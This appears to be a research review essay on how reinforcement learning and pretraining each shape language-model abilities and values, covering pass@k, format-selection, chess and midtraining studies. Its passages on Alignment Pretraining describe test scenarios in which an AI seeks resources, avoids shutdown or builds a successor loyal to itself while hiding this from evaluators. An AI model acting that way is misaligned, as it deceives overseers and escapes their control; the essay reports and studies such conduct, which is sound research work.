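| RL updates | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
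| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 updates, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries) had hardly changed, and on MATH500 it had risen slightly. The difference was just as small with other RL algorithms, and three of the six tested matched the base model or slightly beat it on Omni-MATH. So the range of problems the model could solve stayed about the same after a short run and narrowed with longer training. The runs also fell well short of what a model could achieve just by selecting the best answers the base model already produces. The base model could solve 69% of the Omni-MATH problems in 256 tries, but after 450 updates the trained model solved only 28% in one try.

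In this test, a model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer by luck. This is feasible on AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model had one for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, and the RL model for four of six.

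Judging validity is not easy, though. One base-model solution printed as correct is for a problem about the possessions of a town's 900 residents. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, giving the right answer, 73. A lenient reader would pass the solution because its method is sound, but calling it correct is generous. Lucky answers are less likely in programming because the code has to pass every test, and the curves crossed there too.

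Imitation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 beat its base model by a wide margin at every k. This fits the difference between the two gradients, because a demonstration can teach a model something it would never have sampled.

### How RL chooses among formats

Outsiders don't know exactly what Qwen's pretraining data contain, which limits what researchers can learn about pretraining from experiments on Qwen. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open mathematical text. They mixed in up to three collections of worked problems with recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions as code, in two different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 explains them in ordinary language. They then ran RLVR on GSM8K questions and tracked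 which format the models' answers followed.

During the first pass through the questions, a small model pretrained on all three collections switched to writing almost all its output in TinyGSM's format. Its accuracy rose most sharply at the same time, but its pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training. The reward did not depend on format, so this is a case of a trait spreading because it accompanied correct answers.

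RL usually, though not always, settled on the format that was most accurate beforehand. One small model began with 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's were more accurate, and RL moved the model to that format. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting shares stayed similar and TinyGSM's answers were still more accurate, but RL settled on OpenMathInstruct1's format. That model ended up less accurate than the first.

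Model size also affected which format RL favored. A 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained on the same three collections as the small one, shifted during RL to answering in ordinary language, even though that format had been the least common before RL and less accurate than TinyGSM's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in words. If so, a forecast based only on how common and how successful a habit is before RL will sometimes fail, because the model can improve at one habit faster than at another during RL.

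A stronger KL penalty preserved more variety, as the theory predicts. When the penalty's coefficient was ten times as large, the small model kept some of its ordinary-language answers and reached about the same accuracy.

The effects of RL also went beyond favoring one output format. RL on GSM8K raised the score of the 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three collections from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a harder benchmark. On recent AIME problems, the 1-billion-parameter models gained little or nothing at pass@1 but improved at pass@64, the opposite of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found.

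### Long solutions made of familiar steps

ProRL (Mingjie Liu et al., 2025) claims that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve some problems that extensive sampling from its base model could not, according to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026).

Such a result would not prove that RL taught the model a step it lacked, because gains at each step multiply. For this reason, Byrnes doubts that ProRL found entirely new solutions, and gives an example with 20 steps. A base model that gets each step right 10% of the time completes all 20 with probability $0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$. If RL raises each step to 95%, the probability becomes $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, and pass@10 rises from almost zero to 99%.

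Whether reinforcement learning elicited an ability or created one depends on whether we consider single steps or the whole solution. It elicited the steps by making reliable what the model could already do, and in doing so created the ability to produce a whole solution, which the model could not have reached in any realistic number of tries. Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release should care about the whole solution, because completing a long task 36% of the time, rather than once in 10²⁰ attempts, is a practical ability.

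### Shortcuts that pretraining never showed

Abdulsalam and colleagues built a task that let them check every step a model takes. They invented a language of 20 symbols in which each symbol expands into certain strings, which contract back into it. If b expands to dff, for example, then dff contracts to b. They pretrained a small network on random chains of single expansions and contractions. During reinforcement learning, the network had to contract a long string to one target symbol within 256 tokens, and received a reward only if it ended on the right symbol in the right format.

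The harder problems need more single contractions than fit into 256 tokens, so the network has to find shortcuts. If ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a, then bae can go straight to a. The pretraining data contained no combined steps like this. The experiment therefore defines a new ability as a valid shortcut that was absent from the training data. This standard is stricter and clearer than counting an ability as new because some number of samples failed to solve a problem.

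The problems had five levels of difficulty. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained network solved 62.5% of the problems at the easiest level and none at the two hardest. After RL, it solved problems at those two levels within 16 attempts, even though RL had used only the three easier levels. RL first strengthened the single contractions. Combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 updates and were more common than single ones by about 12,500.

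The token limit explains part of the difference. Above the easiest level, the step-by-step solution did not fit within the limit, and with a higher one the pretrained network might have solved more of those problems that way. RL did add an ability in this experiment, but it did so by combining parts the network already knew into a shorter procedure.

The strategies the network learned through RL depended on how contractions were arranged in its pretraining data. When contractions were rarer, the network never reliably learned shortcuts. Raising their overall number without chaining them together hardly helped. A network that had seen contractions in sustained sequences learned the shortcuts earlier and used them more. The same reward therefore produced different strategies after different pretraining, even when the pretraining sets contained similar numbers of contractions.

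They also compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model trains by next-token prediction on its own successful answers. Rejection fine-tuning improved performance faster than RL at first, then levelled off. The model trained this way tried many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules of the language. Because the reward checked only the format and the last symbol, an answer could succeed despite containing an invalid step, and the model was then trained to reproduce that step.

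The RL algorithm, GRPO, compares successes with failures on the same prompt. For any feature of an answer, the push is proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

where $n$ of the $G$ sampled answers succeed, and $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures contain the feature. Suppose that 4 of 16 answers succeed, and that an invalid step appears in two of the successes and nine of the failures. The result is 2/4 − 9/12, or −0.25, so GRPO makes the step rarer, even though half of the successful answers contain it.

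This explanation applies to small groups of samples. With unlimited samples from the current model, copying successes would also make the invalid step less common, because the step appears less often in successful answers than in answers overall. The experiment still shows that the two methods can leave a model with different habits even when they use the same prompts and definition of success. This qualifies the earlier finding in *RL in Name Only?* that fine-tuning on graded answers does about as well as GRPO.

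To test whether a real language model behaves similarly, Abdulsalam and colleagues had Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits. They replaced the operations' names with meaningless tokens and used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the model to remove one gate at a time. After SFT, it solved 39 of 40 circuits for which this method fit within the token limit, but it rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning (RL), it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each, and every successful solution used at least one valid shortcut.

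During RL, the model also learned a shortcut that its training problems never required. The shortcut is that "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" always equals X, because "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false. The model applied this rule correctly on seven of nine circuits where it was useful, so it had learned something more general than the strings that earned rewards.

This test isolates new abilities less well than the one with the invented language. Qwen3-4B had probably read a lot of Boolean algebra in pretraining, and renaming the operations makes that knowledge harder to use without removing it. The comparison also starts from the SFT model, so it provides little evidence about what the original base model could have done with a good prompt.

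### When no attempt succeeds

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) asks when RL can combine skills that a model has practised only separately. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then into 53451. Each test problem requires two to four operations, including at least one of each kind.

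Qu trained three small models until they could perform each of two operations almost perfectly on its own. None of them solved any of 150 held-out combinations in 64 attempts. Qu then gave each model the same 150 RL updates, and repeated the experiment after showing the models 100 worked combinations.

| Model | Pass@1 with no worked combinations, before and after RL | Pass@1 with 100 worked combinations, before and after RL |
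|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% |

Two of the models learned nothing from RL alone, because they never produced a correct combination to reward. Gemma did learn, apparently because it had occasionally produced one before RL. Qu found that it had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, so its success rate may have been as low as one in 20,000 samples. Gemma had looked like an exception because it solved none of the 150 other problems it was tested on.

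In this study, a new ability means success on combinations that the model did not solve in 64 attempts before RL. By that standard Gemma gained a new ability, although it had already solved a few similar problems in 128,000 attempts on the training set. Qu concludes that one cannot say whether RL creates abilities without specifying what the model can already do. If the model can already produce whole solutions, RL makes them more reliable. If it can produce only the parts, RL may combine them, provided that sampling produces a combination. If it lacks a part, it usually needs demonstrations first.

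Three models that had practised only one of the two operations scored zero both before and after RL. After training on 300 worked examples that combined the operations, they solved a few problems, and RL then raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%. They still failed almost every time when Qu tested the missing operation by itself. An ability can evidently be present in one context and absent in another, so tests of the separate operations may not predict how well a model combines them.

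The same idea may reconcile some of the results from larger models. Qu cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which the effect of RL depended on the stages before it. SFT followed by RL narrowed the range of answers, while RL applied directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints improved success at large k as well as at k = 1.

### Correct and incorrect moves in chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to examine in more detail the change that pass@k summarizes. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and ran RL on puzzles with one best move at each step. For any position, they could estimate the probability the model gave each legal move before and after RL.

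On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, which Shen and colleagues call tail discovery. This is a much weaker standard for a new ability than the model failing to find the move in 1,024 samples. If the model chose at random among 30 legal moves, each would have a probability of about 3%. A move with a probability of 4% would appear at least once in 16 samples 48% of the time, so in the pass@k debate it would count as one the model could already find.

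RL also strengthened some of the model's mistakes. On hard puzzles, the correct move often stayed outside the top three while the wrong move the model already preferred became even more likely. The test positions were not in the training set, so the model was generalising from RL training on other positions. Together with tail discovery, these strengthened mistakes help explain why pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models although pass@1 kept rising.

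If RL only sharpened the existing distribution, applying one exponent to all the old probabilities would reproduce the new ones. Shen and colleagues fitted such an exponent and found that it worked only moderately well and varied a lot between positions. Sharpening therefore describes the average effect but not much of what happens in individual cases.

Pretraining still strongly predicted the results of RL. Models with lower next-token loss on human games did better after a given amount of RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. Models with more pretraining data also improved faster during RL. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same two relationships.

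### How far the results reach

These tests always use a somewhat arbitrary cut-off between old and new abilities, whether it is 64 attempts, 1,024 attempts or a probability of 5%. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure based on information. It estimates how much generalisable information a model absorbed from the area between its loss during training and its final loss on new data. A model that already has the parts of a skill absorbs less and less from each further example, while one that has to learn the concepts from scratch absorbs more per example as it learns the basics. In principle, this distinguishes eliciting a skill from teaching it without counting attempts.

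The experiments are also small by current standards. Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters and belonged to an older generation of open models. Zhao and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Qu used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the logic-circuit test used one with 4 billion. Anthropic writes in its *persona selection model* that the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that it expects the growth to continue. Runs far longer than 450 updates could narrow a model further, as the trend in the table suggests, or give it time to build procedures like the shortcuts in the invented language. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger RL runs would eventually surpass the base model, and suggest that practice on tasks with many rounds of feedback might help. Outsiders can't easily repeat the pass@k test on commercial models because it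 requires the base version, which companies seldom release.

### Reasoning habits, and the absence of values

Pass@k at large k measures ability and is almost unaffected by disposition, since one success in a thousand attempts is enough. The studies agree that RL has large effects on how often a model succeeds. In the table above, RL more than doubled Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 but changed its pass@256 by no more than about a point. Even if RL only reweights what the base model can already do, it still changes the model's disposition, because it changes how often the model does those things.

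Backtracking and checking are each both an ability and a tendency. In the problem about the town of 900 residents, the base model gets a negative number of people, writes that this is impossible and starts again, though no RL had taught it to do so. But Qwen's pretraining data, which are undisclosed, include synthetic mathematics and code, so this behavior may not have come from ordinary web text.

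Qu summarises work by Gandhi and colleagues on four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the answer. Models without these habits improved less under the same RL than models with them, and further pretraining on text rich in the habits led to larger gains from later RL. Pretraining therefore seems to set how often a model uses these habits at first, and RL increases their use where they lead to correct answers.

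These experiments rewarded only success at a task, and none measured values such as honesty or concern for the user. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) claims that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training elicits and refines one of them. This resembles Yue and colleagues' claim about reasoning, but results on mathematics can't establish a claim about character. A correct proof may be far outside what a base model ever samples, whereas honest and dishonest people are both common in its training text, so RL probably doesn't need to create most everyday character traits. The remaining question is which traits RL makes frequent. The closest parallel here is the choice of format in *Echo Chamber*, which depended partly on the model's size and on how often one collection appeared in pretraining, even though every run used the same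 reward.

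## Experiments that change the pretraining data or the base model

Researchers can also test values with a design like that of *Echo Chamber*. They give models different text before fine-tuning, fine-tune them all in the same way, and check whether their values still differ. Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so many groups instead add documents late in training or start from existing base models.

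In an early experiment, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues scored pretraining text by how well it fitted human preferences. In one method, they put a marker before each passage to label it good or bad. The model still learned to predict all the text, including the bad passages, but a developer could then prompt the model for good text by starting with the good marker. The team found that using preferences during pretraining worked better than adding them afterwards. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues (2025) similarly found that including safeguards in pretraining made models less vulnerable to malicious attacks.

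### Adding documents about AI

Web text contains a lot about AI, from novels about murderous computers to research papers on how a model might deceive its makers. If a chatbot answers by predicting what an AI would do, it could learn to behave badly from text that warns about bad behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*, which they describe as the first controlled test of it.

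The experiment compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens and midtrained on 50 billion. The baseline model was trained on ordinary text. For the second model, a keyword filter removed most text about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeats of other documents replaced it. The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and AIs behaving well for the other.

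The test consists of 4,174 questions with two options each, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, an AI has to design its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while hiding this from evaluators. The misaligned option always offers something that would help an AI pursue almost any goal, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. A model that chose at random would score 50%.

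Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from source texts that the team supplied. It based 2,671 of them on articles and podcasts, and the synthetic documents describe AIs in the same scenarios as these questions. It based the other 1,503 on a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices for the four base models before and after identical SFT (2.15 million conversations) and DPO (270,000 pairs of answers).

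| Pretraining text | Base model, article questions | Base model, held-out questions | After SFT and DPO, article questions | After SFT and DPO, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Misaligned documents added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Aligned documents added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

Among the base models, the aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. The misaligned documents raised the rate by only six points on the article questions and had no effect on the held-out ones. Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points, but some of that drop may have little to do with how people write about AI. The filter flagged any page that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous", so it also removed a lot of writing about science, software and the military.

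For each article question, the training data included about 2,800 documents describing an AI that made the right choice in a similar scenario, which is close to training on the answers. The held-out questions are a better test because the drop from 40% to 6% on them can't come from memorised answers. But they have the same format and writer as the article questions and cover many of the same worries about AI.

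Other results suggest that the documents changed how the model answers dilemmas about AI more than they changed its general character. The base models hardly differed on a standard test of five broad personality traits. Before fine-tuning, the model trained on aligned documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences in such traits. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, which worked much less well than the targeted documents.

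### What survived fine-tuning

The baseline and the model trained with aligned documents differed by 36 points before post-training and by 22 points after it (29 points if the prompt began by telling the model that it was an AI assistant). So in this experiment, most of the effect of the pretraining text on these choices remained after SFT and DPO.

However, the safety examples used in fine-tuning dealt mainly with toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test is about deception and seeking power. Tice and colleagues attribute the slight rise, from 9% to 13%, in the model with aligned documents to this mismatch. Their experiment shows that a habit from pretraining can survive fine-tuning on other matters, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if developers trained directly against the habit. OLMo 3 7B, a model of similar size that was not trained on these documents,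 scored 15% on the article questions after its own post-training. Its pretraining also differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but a model can evidently reach a low score without these documents.

The added documents, though only 1% of the data, came to about 5.5 billion tokens. The entire SFT stage had roughly 4 billion, and only a small part of those were from safety conversations.

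The study's biggest gap is that it had no RL stage, where the theory predicts that common habits will grow at the expense of rare ones. The models also answered the tests with a letter instead of taking an action, because models this small can't handle realistic tasks with tools. The team trained one model per condition, and the error bars cover different wordings of the prompt, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

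That last limit matters most for the oddest result in the table. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout pretraining was the worst of the four base models, but after fine-tuning it did better than the baseline on both sets of questions. Fine-tuning cut its rate of misaligned choices on the article questions by 24 points, compared with 10 for the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, a base model's tendencies can be a poor guide to those of the finished model, even when every model gets the same fine-tuning. The same model had also become less misaligned early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on misaligned documents at the same rate. The team has no clear explanation for this.

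### Whether models revert to pretraining

Even where fine-tuning changes a behaviour, the old tendency might remain in the network and return later. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) reported that models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. Its evidence suggests that this effect, which the paper calls elasticity, grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. A strong version of the effect would give pretraining a special status, since any later training, even on something harmless, could restore the original disposition.

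Tice and colleagues tested this by training their fine-tuned models on about 730 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models' rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly where post-training had left them, regardless of their pretraining data. Post-training had lowered the baseline model's rate by only about 10 points, so a partial reversion might have been hard to see. But it had lowered the rate of the model pretrained with misaligned documents by 24 points, and that model didn't revert either. The experiment covers only one kind of further training on one set of small models, so it doesn't refute Ji and colleagues, but it is evidence against treating reversion as a general law.

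The benefits of good pretraining data weren't permanent either. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on harmful advice about medicine, money or sport, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one pretrained on aligned documents.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data between base models

Researchers can also study the influence of pretraining without pretraining a new model. They can take two existing base models and fine-tune each separately on the same two datasets, which gives the four-cell design of the flattery example. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this design in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to study cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people.

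Their base models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo is usually fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a dataset of conversations, and T5 on Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. The team fine-tuned each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases. For each bias, they compared the model's answer to a neutral question with its answer to a version designed to trigger the bias. To test anchoring, for example, they asked the model what share of a budget it would allocate, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the two answers gives a score from −1 to 1.

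Each fine-tuned model has a list of 32 scores, and the distance between two lists measures how much the models' biases differ. Models with the same base were on average 11% closer than models with different bases. Models with the same fine-tuning data were only 4% closer than models with different fine-tuning data, which was not statistically significant. An algorithm that was given more detailed scores, but not the models' origins, sorted the models into two groups that matched the base models with two exceptions.

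Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining mainly shapes these biases. The ranking is convincing for these models, but an 11% difference in distance is small. The direction along which the models' detailed scores differed most separated the two base models but accounted for only 16% of the variance. The next direction accounted for 14% and partly reflected the fine-tuning data. Chance also affected the scores, because when the team repeated the original fine-tuning with three seeds, the average bias scores correlated with the original models' scores at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

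Two of the biases are worth a closer look, because the base models barely had them.

| Bias | OLMo before fine-tuning | OLMo after | T5 before fine-tuning | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Judging valid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |

These figures are for the original fine-tuned models. After the swap, most models built on OLMo still had negative scores and most built on T5 had positive ones. The base model largely determined the direction of the bias, so pretraining explains the difference between the two models, but the bias hardly appeared until fine-tuning.

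Swapping the base model also changes more than the pretraining text. T5 and OLMo differ in size and architecture, and any of these differences could affect their biases. Itzhak and colleagues partly addressed this by testing models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral, which are about the same size. The biases of these models also grouped by base model, but there were only six models. All the fine-tuning in the controlled experiment was SFT, which also trains a model to predict text, so the experiment didn't test the effect of reward.

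### Reward models inherit values from their base

Developers rarely build the reward model for RLHF from nothing. They start with a language model, change its output to a single score, and train it on human comparisons with a loss such as this one:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{better}}) - r(x,y_{\text{worse}})\big)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. If the comparisons contain little information about some question of value, this loss does little to directly change any leaning the network already had on it.

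In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for value biases in ten leading reward models based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work, the group had found that a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

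The new study used lists of words that psychologists have sorted into agency (success, ability, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship). Across 54 versions of the question, models based on Llama ranked agency words higher than models based on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models.

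The same split appeared in the probabilities that both the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of the underlying language models gave to these words. This suggests that the split comes from pretraining, although the companies don't disclose all their data, which may include text by earlier assistants.

To rule out differences in how developers had trained the reward models, Christian and colleagues trained their own from small Gemma and Llama models, using identical settings and data. With about 77,000 human comparisons, the gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Another group's reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method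 deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may also have preserved its values.

These findings make it harder to separate the effects of prediction from those of reward. The optimal policy for RL with a KL penalty multiplies $p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ by $e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. Pretraining influences the first factor, and if the reward model started as a language model, it also influences the second, which then doesn't reflect human preferences alone.

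Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to recommend a job with more freedom or one closer to family, and the human comparisons never touch on that choice. One reward model scores the family answer 0.2 higher because of its base, and another scores it 0.2 lower. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds change by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The first reward model would produce a chatbot that recommends family 88% of the time, and the second one that does so 12% of the time. A researcher who compared each chatbot before and after RL would find that reward had created the preference. That would be true of the training step, but the preference would have come from the text that some language model learned to predict. (This example is invented. Christian and colleagues measured the reward models and inferred what they would do to a chatbot.)

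They also use the formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are two language models and $c(x)$ doesn't depend on the answer. Under mild conditions, one can therefore describe any language model as the result of reward training on any other, with a suitable reward. Christian and colleagues worked out the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama one, giving more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to use. The word with the highest reward was "Freedom", and apart from a formatting symbol the lowest was "Love". Across 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" always came out ahead of "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size. Nobody trained Llama from Gemma, so this reward is only a way of describing how they differ. It does mean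 that the outputs of two models can't show whether prediction or reward caused the difference between them.

The blurring applies to RLHF and any other method in which a language model does the grading, but not to automatic checks such as unit tests, whose results don't depend on values like freedom or family.

### Documents added just before fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues also added their documents later in training. They trained some models on about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining only, a tenth or less of the full amount, and others on a similar quantity in a short extra stage after midtraining. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions before and after the same SFT and DPO.

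| When the model read the documents | Aligned documents, before and after | Misaligned documents, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 45 → 35 | 45 → 35 |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 9 → 13 | 51 → 27 |
| Midtraining only | 6 → 24 | 67 → 45 |
| After midtraining | 1 → 15 | 74 → 46 |

Late documents had the strongest effect on base models, probably because little other text followed to dilute them. After fine-tuning, the model trained on aligned documents throughout did best, but the one trained on them at the very end came close with much less data. Misaligned documents made a model worse than the baseline only if they came late. Since late documents are effective, developers can add them to an existing model without repeating its pretraining. "Pretraining" in the title *Alignment Pretraining* covers both the whole of a model's training on text and a short stage just before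 fine-tuning.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used the short course of training to influence what a model learns from later fine-tuning. They first trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec, which is a developer's description of how its model should behave. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, these documents included internal memos, research reports and blog posts. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of the wanted behaviour.

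In a toy experiment from *Model Spec Midtraining*, one model was trained on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by a belief in affordable goods, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by support for America. Both models were then fine-tuned identically on chat transcripts showing those preferences, and each generalised according to the value in its documents. Li and colleagues report that the method also substantially reduced harmful actions by models working as agents.

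Bayesian reasoning can help explain the cheese result. The documents set the model's initial odds between the two explanations, and the transcripts can't change those odds because they fit both explanations equally well. Similarly, reward doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded answers. The same reasoning predicts that a small number of examples could undo the documents' effect. If the documents make one explanation a million times more likely than the other, but each new example is twice as likely under the less likely explanation, twenty examples would cancel the advantage.

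*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness of that kind. Its models had to choose which of five trading ships to send on a route. Some had read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fictional charter, and others had read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All then learned from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had read about profit.

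The team then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Afterwards, the first model followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the second chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%. Across three model sizes and up to a billion tokens of documents, the mix of fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than the amount of midtraining did. Documents can therefore determine behaviour that fine-tuning leaves ambiguous, but a few contrary fine-tuning examples can outweigh them.

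The documents also helped only partly with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues removed stories of dispatchers obeying those two clauses and left only general descriptions. Some of the benefit of midtraining may therefore come from demonstrations inside the documents, which would make it more like early SFT than like learning a principle.

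### Knowing about a trait and having it

After training on the 2% of contrary examples, the model that had been trained on text about the charter still described and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, but it mostly chose profit. A model can evidently learn what it is supposed to value without acting on it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers ran into the same problem in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. They wrote a short list of traits for Gemini 3 Flash and generated Reddit threads, emails, blog posts and research papers describing a world in which Gemini has them. They also generated chats in which the assistant shows the traits, and used those chats for supervised fine-tuning. Their early midtrained models could name the traits when asked about important values, but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

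SFT improved results on all four of Google DeepMind's safety tests, which involved situations unlike the training chats. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm delusions. Midtraining improved most of the results and often added to the benefit of SFT, but it took weeks of failed attempts, many of which badly damaged the model's abilities. When the team used SFT to teach clarification of unclear requests, the model began to ask for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?". Google DeepMind's explanation is that the model can reduce its loss by showing a trait all the time if nearly every example shows that trait in a situation that calls for it.

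### Adding reinforcement learning

Only two of these experiments include RL. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak et al., March 2026) tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. After standard pretraining, one copy was trained on about 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on as many tokens of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

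On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the first study and mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the two models trained on extra documents scored about the same on most measures, and both did at least as well as the model without them. On one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. In tasks where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

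OpenAI suggests that any document about AI safety may make the subject more salient to a model, however the AI in it behaves. Most of the conversation scores also improved during RL, even though it rewarded only correct answers. The result casts serious doubt on the idea that a few hundred million tokens of stories will shape a capable model, but the experiment didn't test documents spread throughout pretraining or a carefully written spec.

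Baines and colleagues compared SFT and RL using a newer Gemma model and the trading ships. The charter and profit again led to the same choice in the tasks. With SFT, the model that had read about the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than the one that hadn't. With RL and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models came to favour profit.

The reward did not distinguish between the two motives, so under the simple theory the original balance should have persisted. RL may have favoured the profit motive because comparing prices is easier than applying a charter with seven clauses. A model that tried to follow the charter would then make more mistakes and earn less reward. This would be another case of a trait spreading because it accompanies correct answers.

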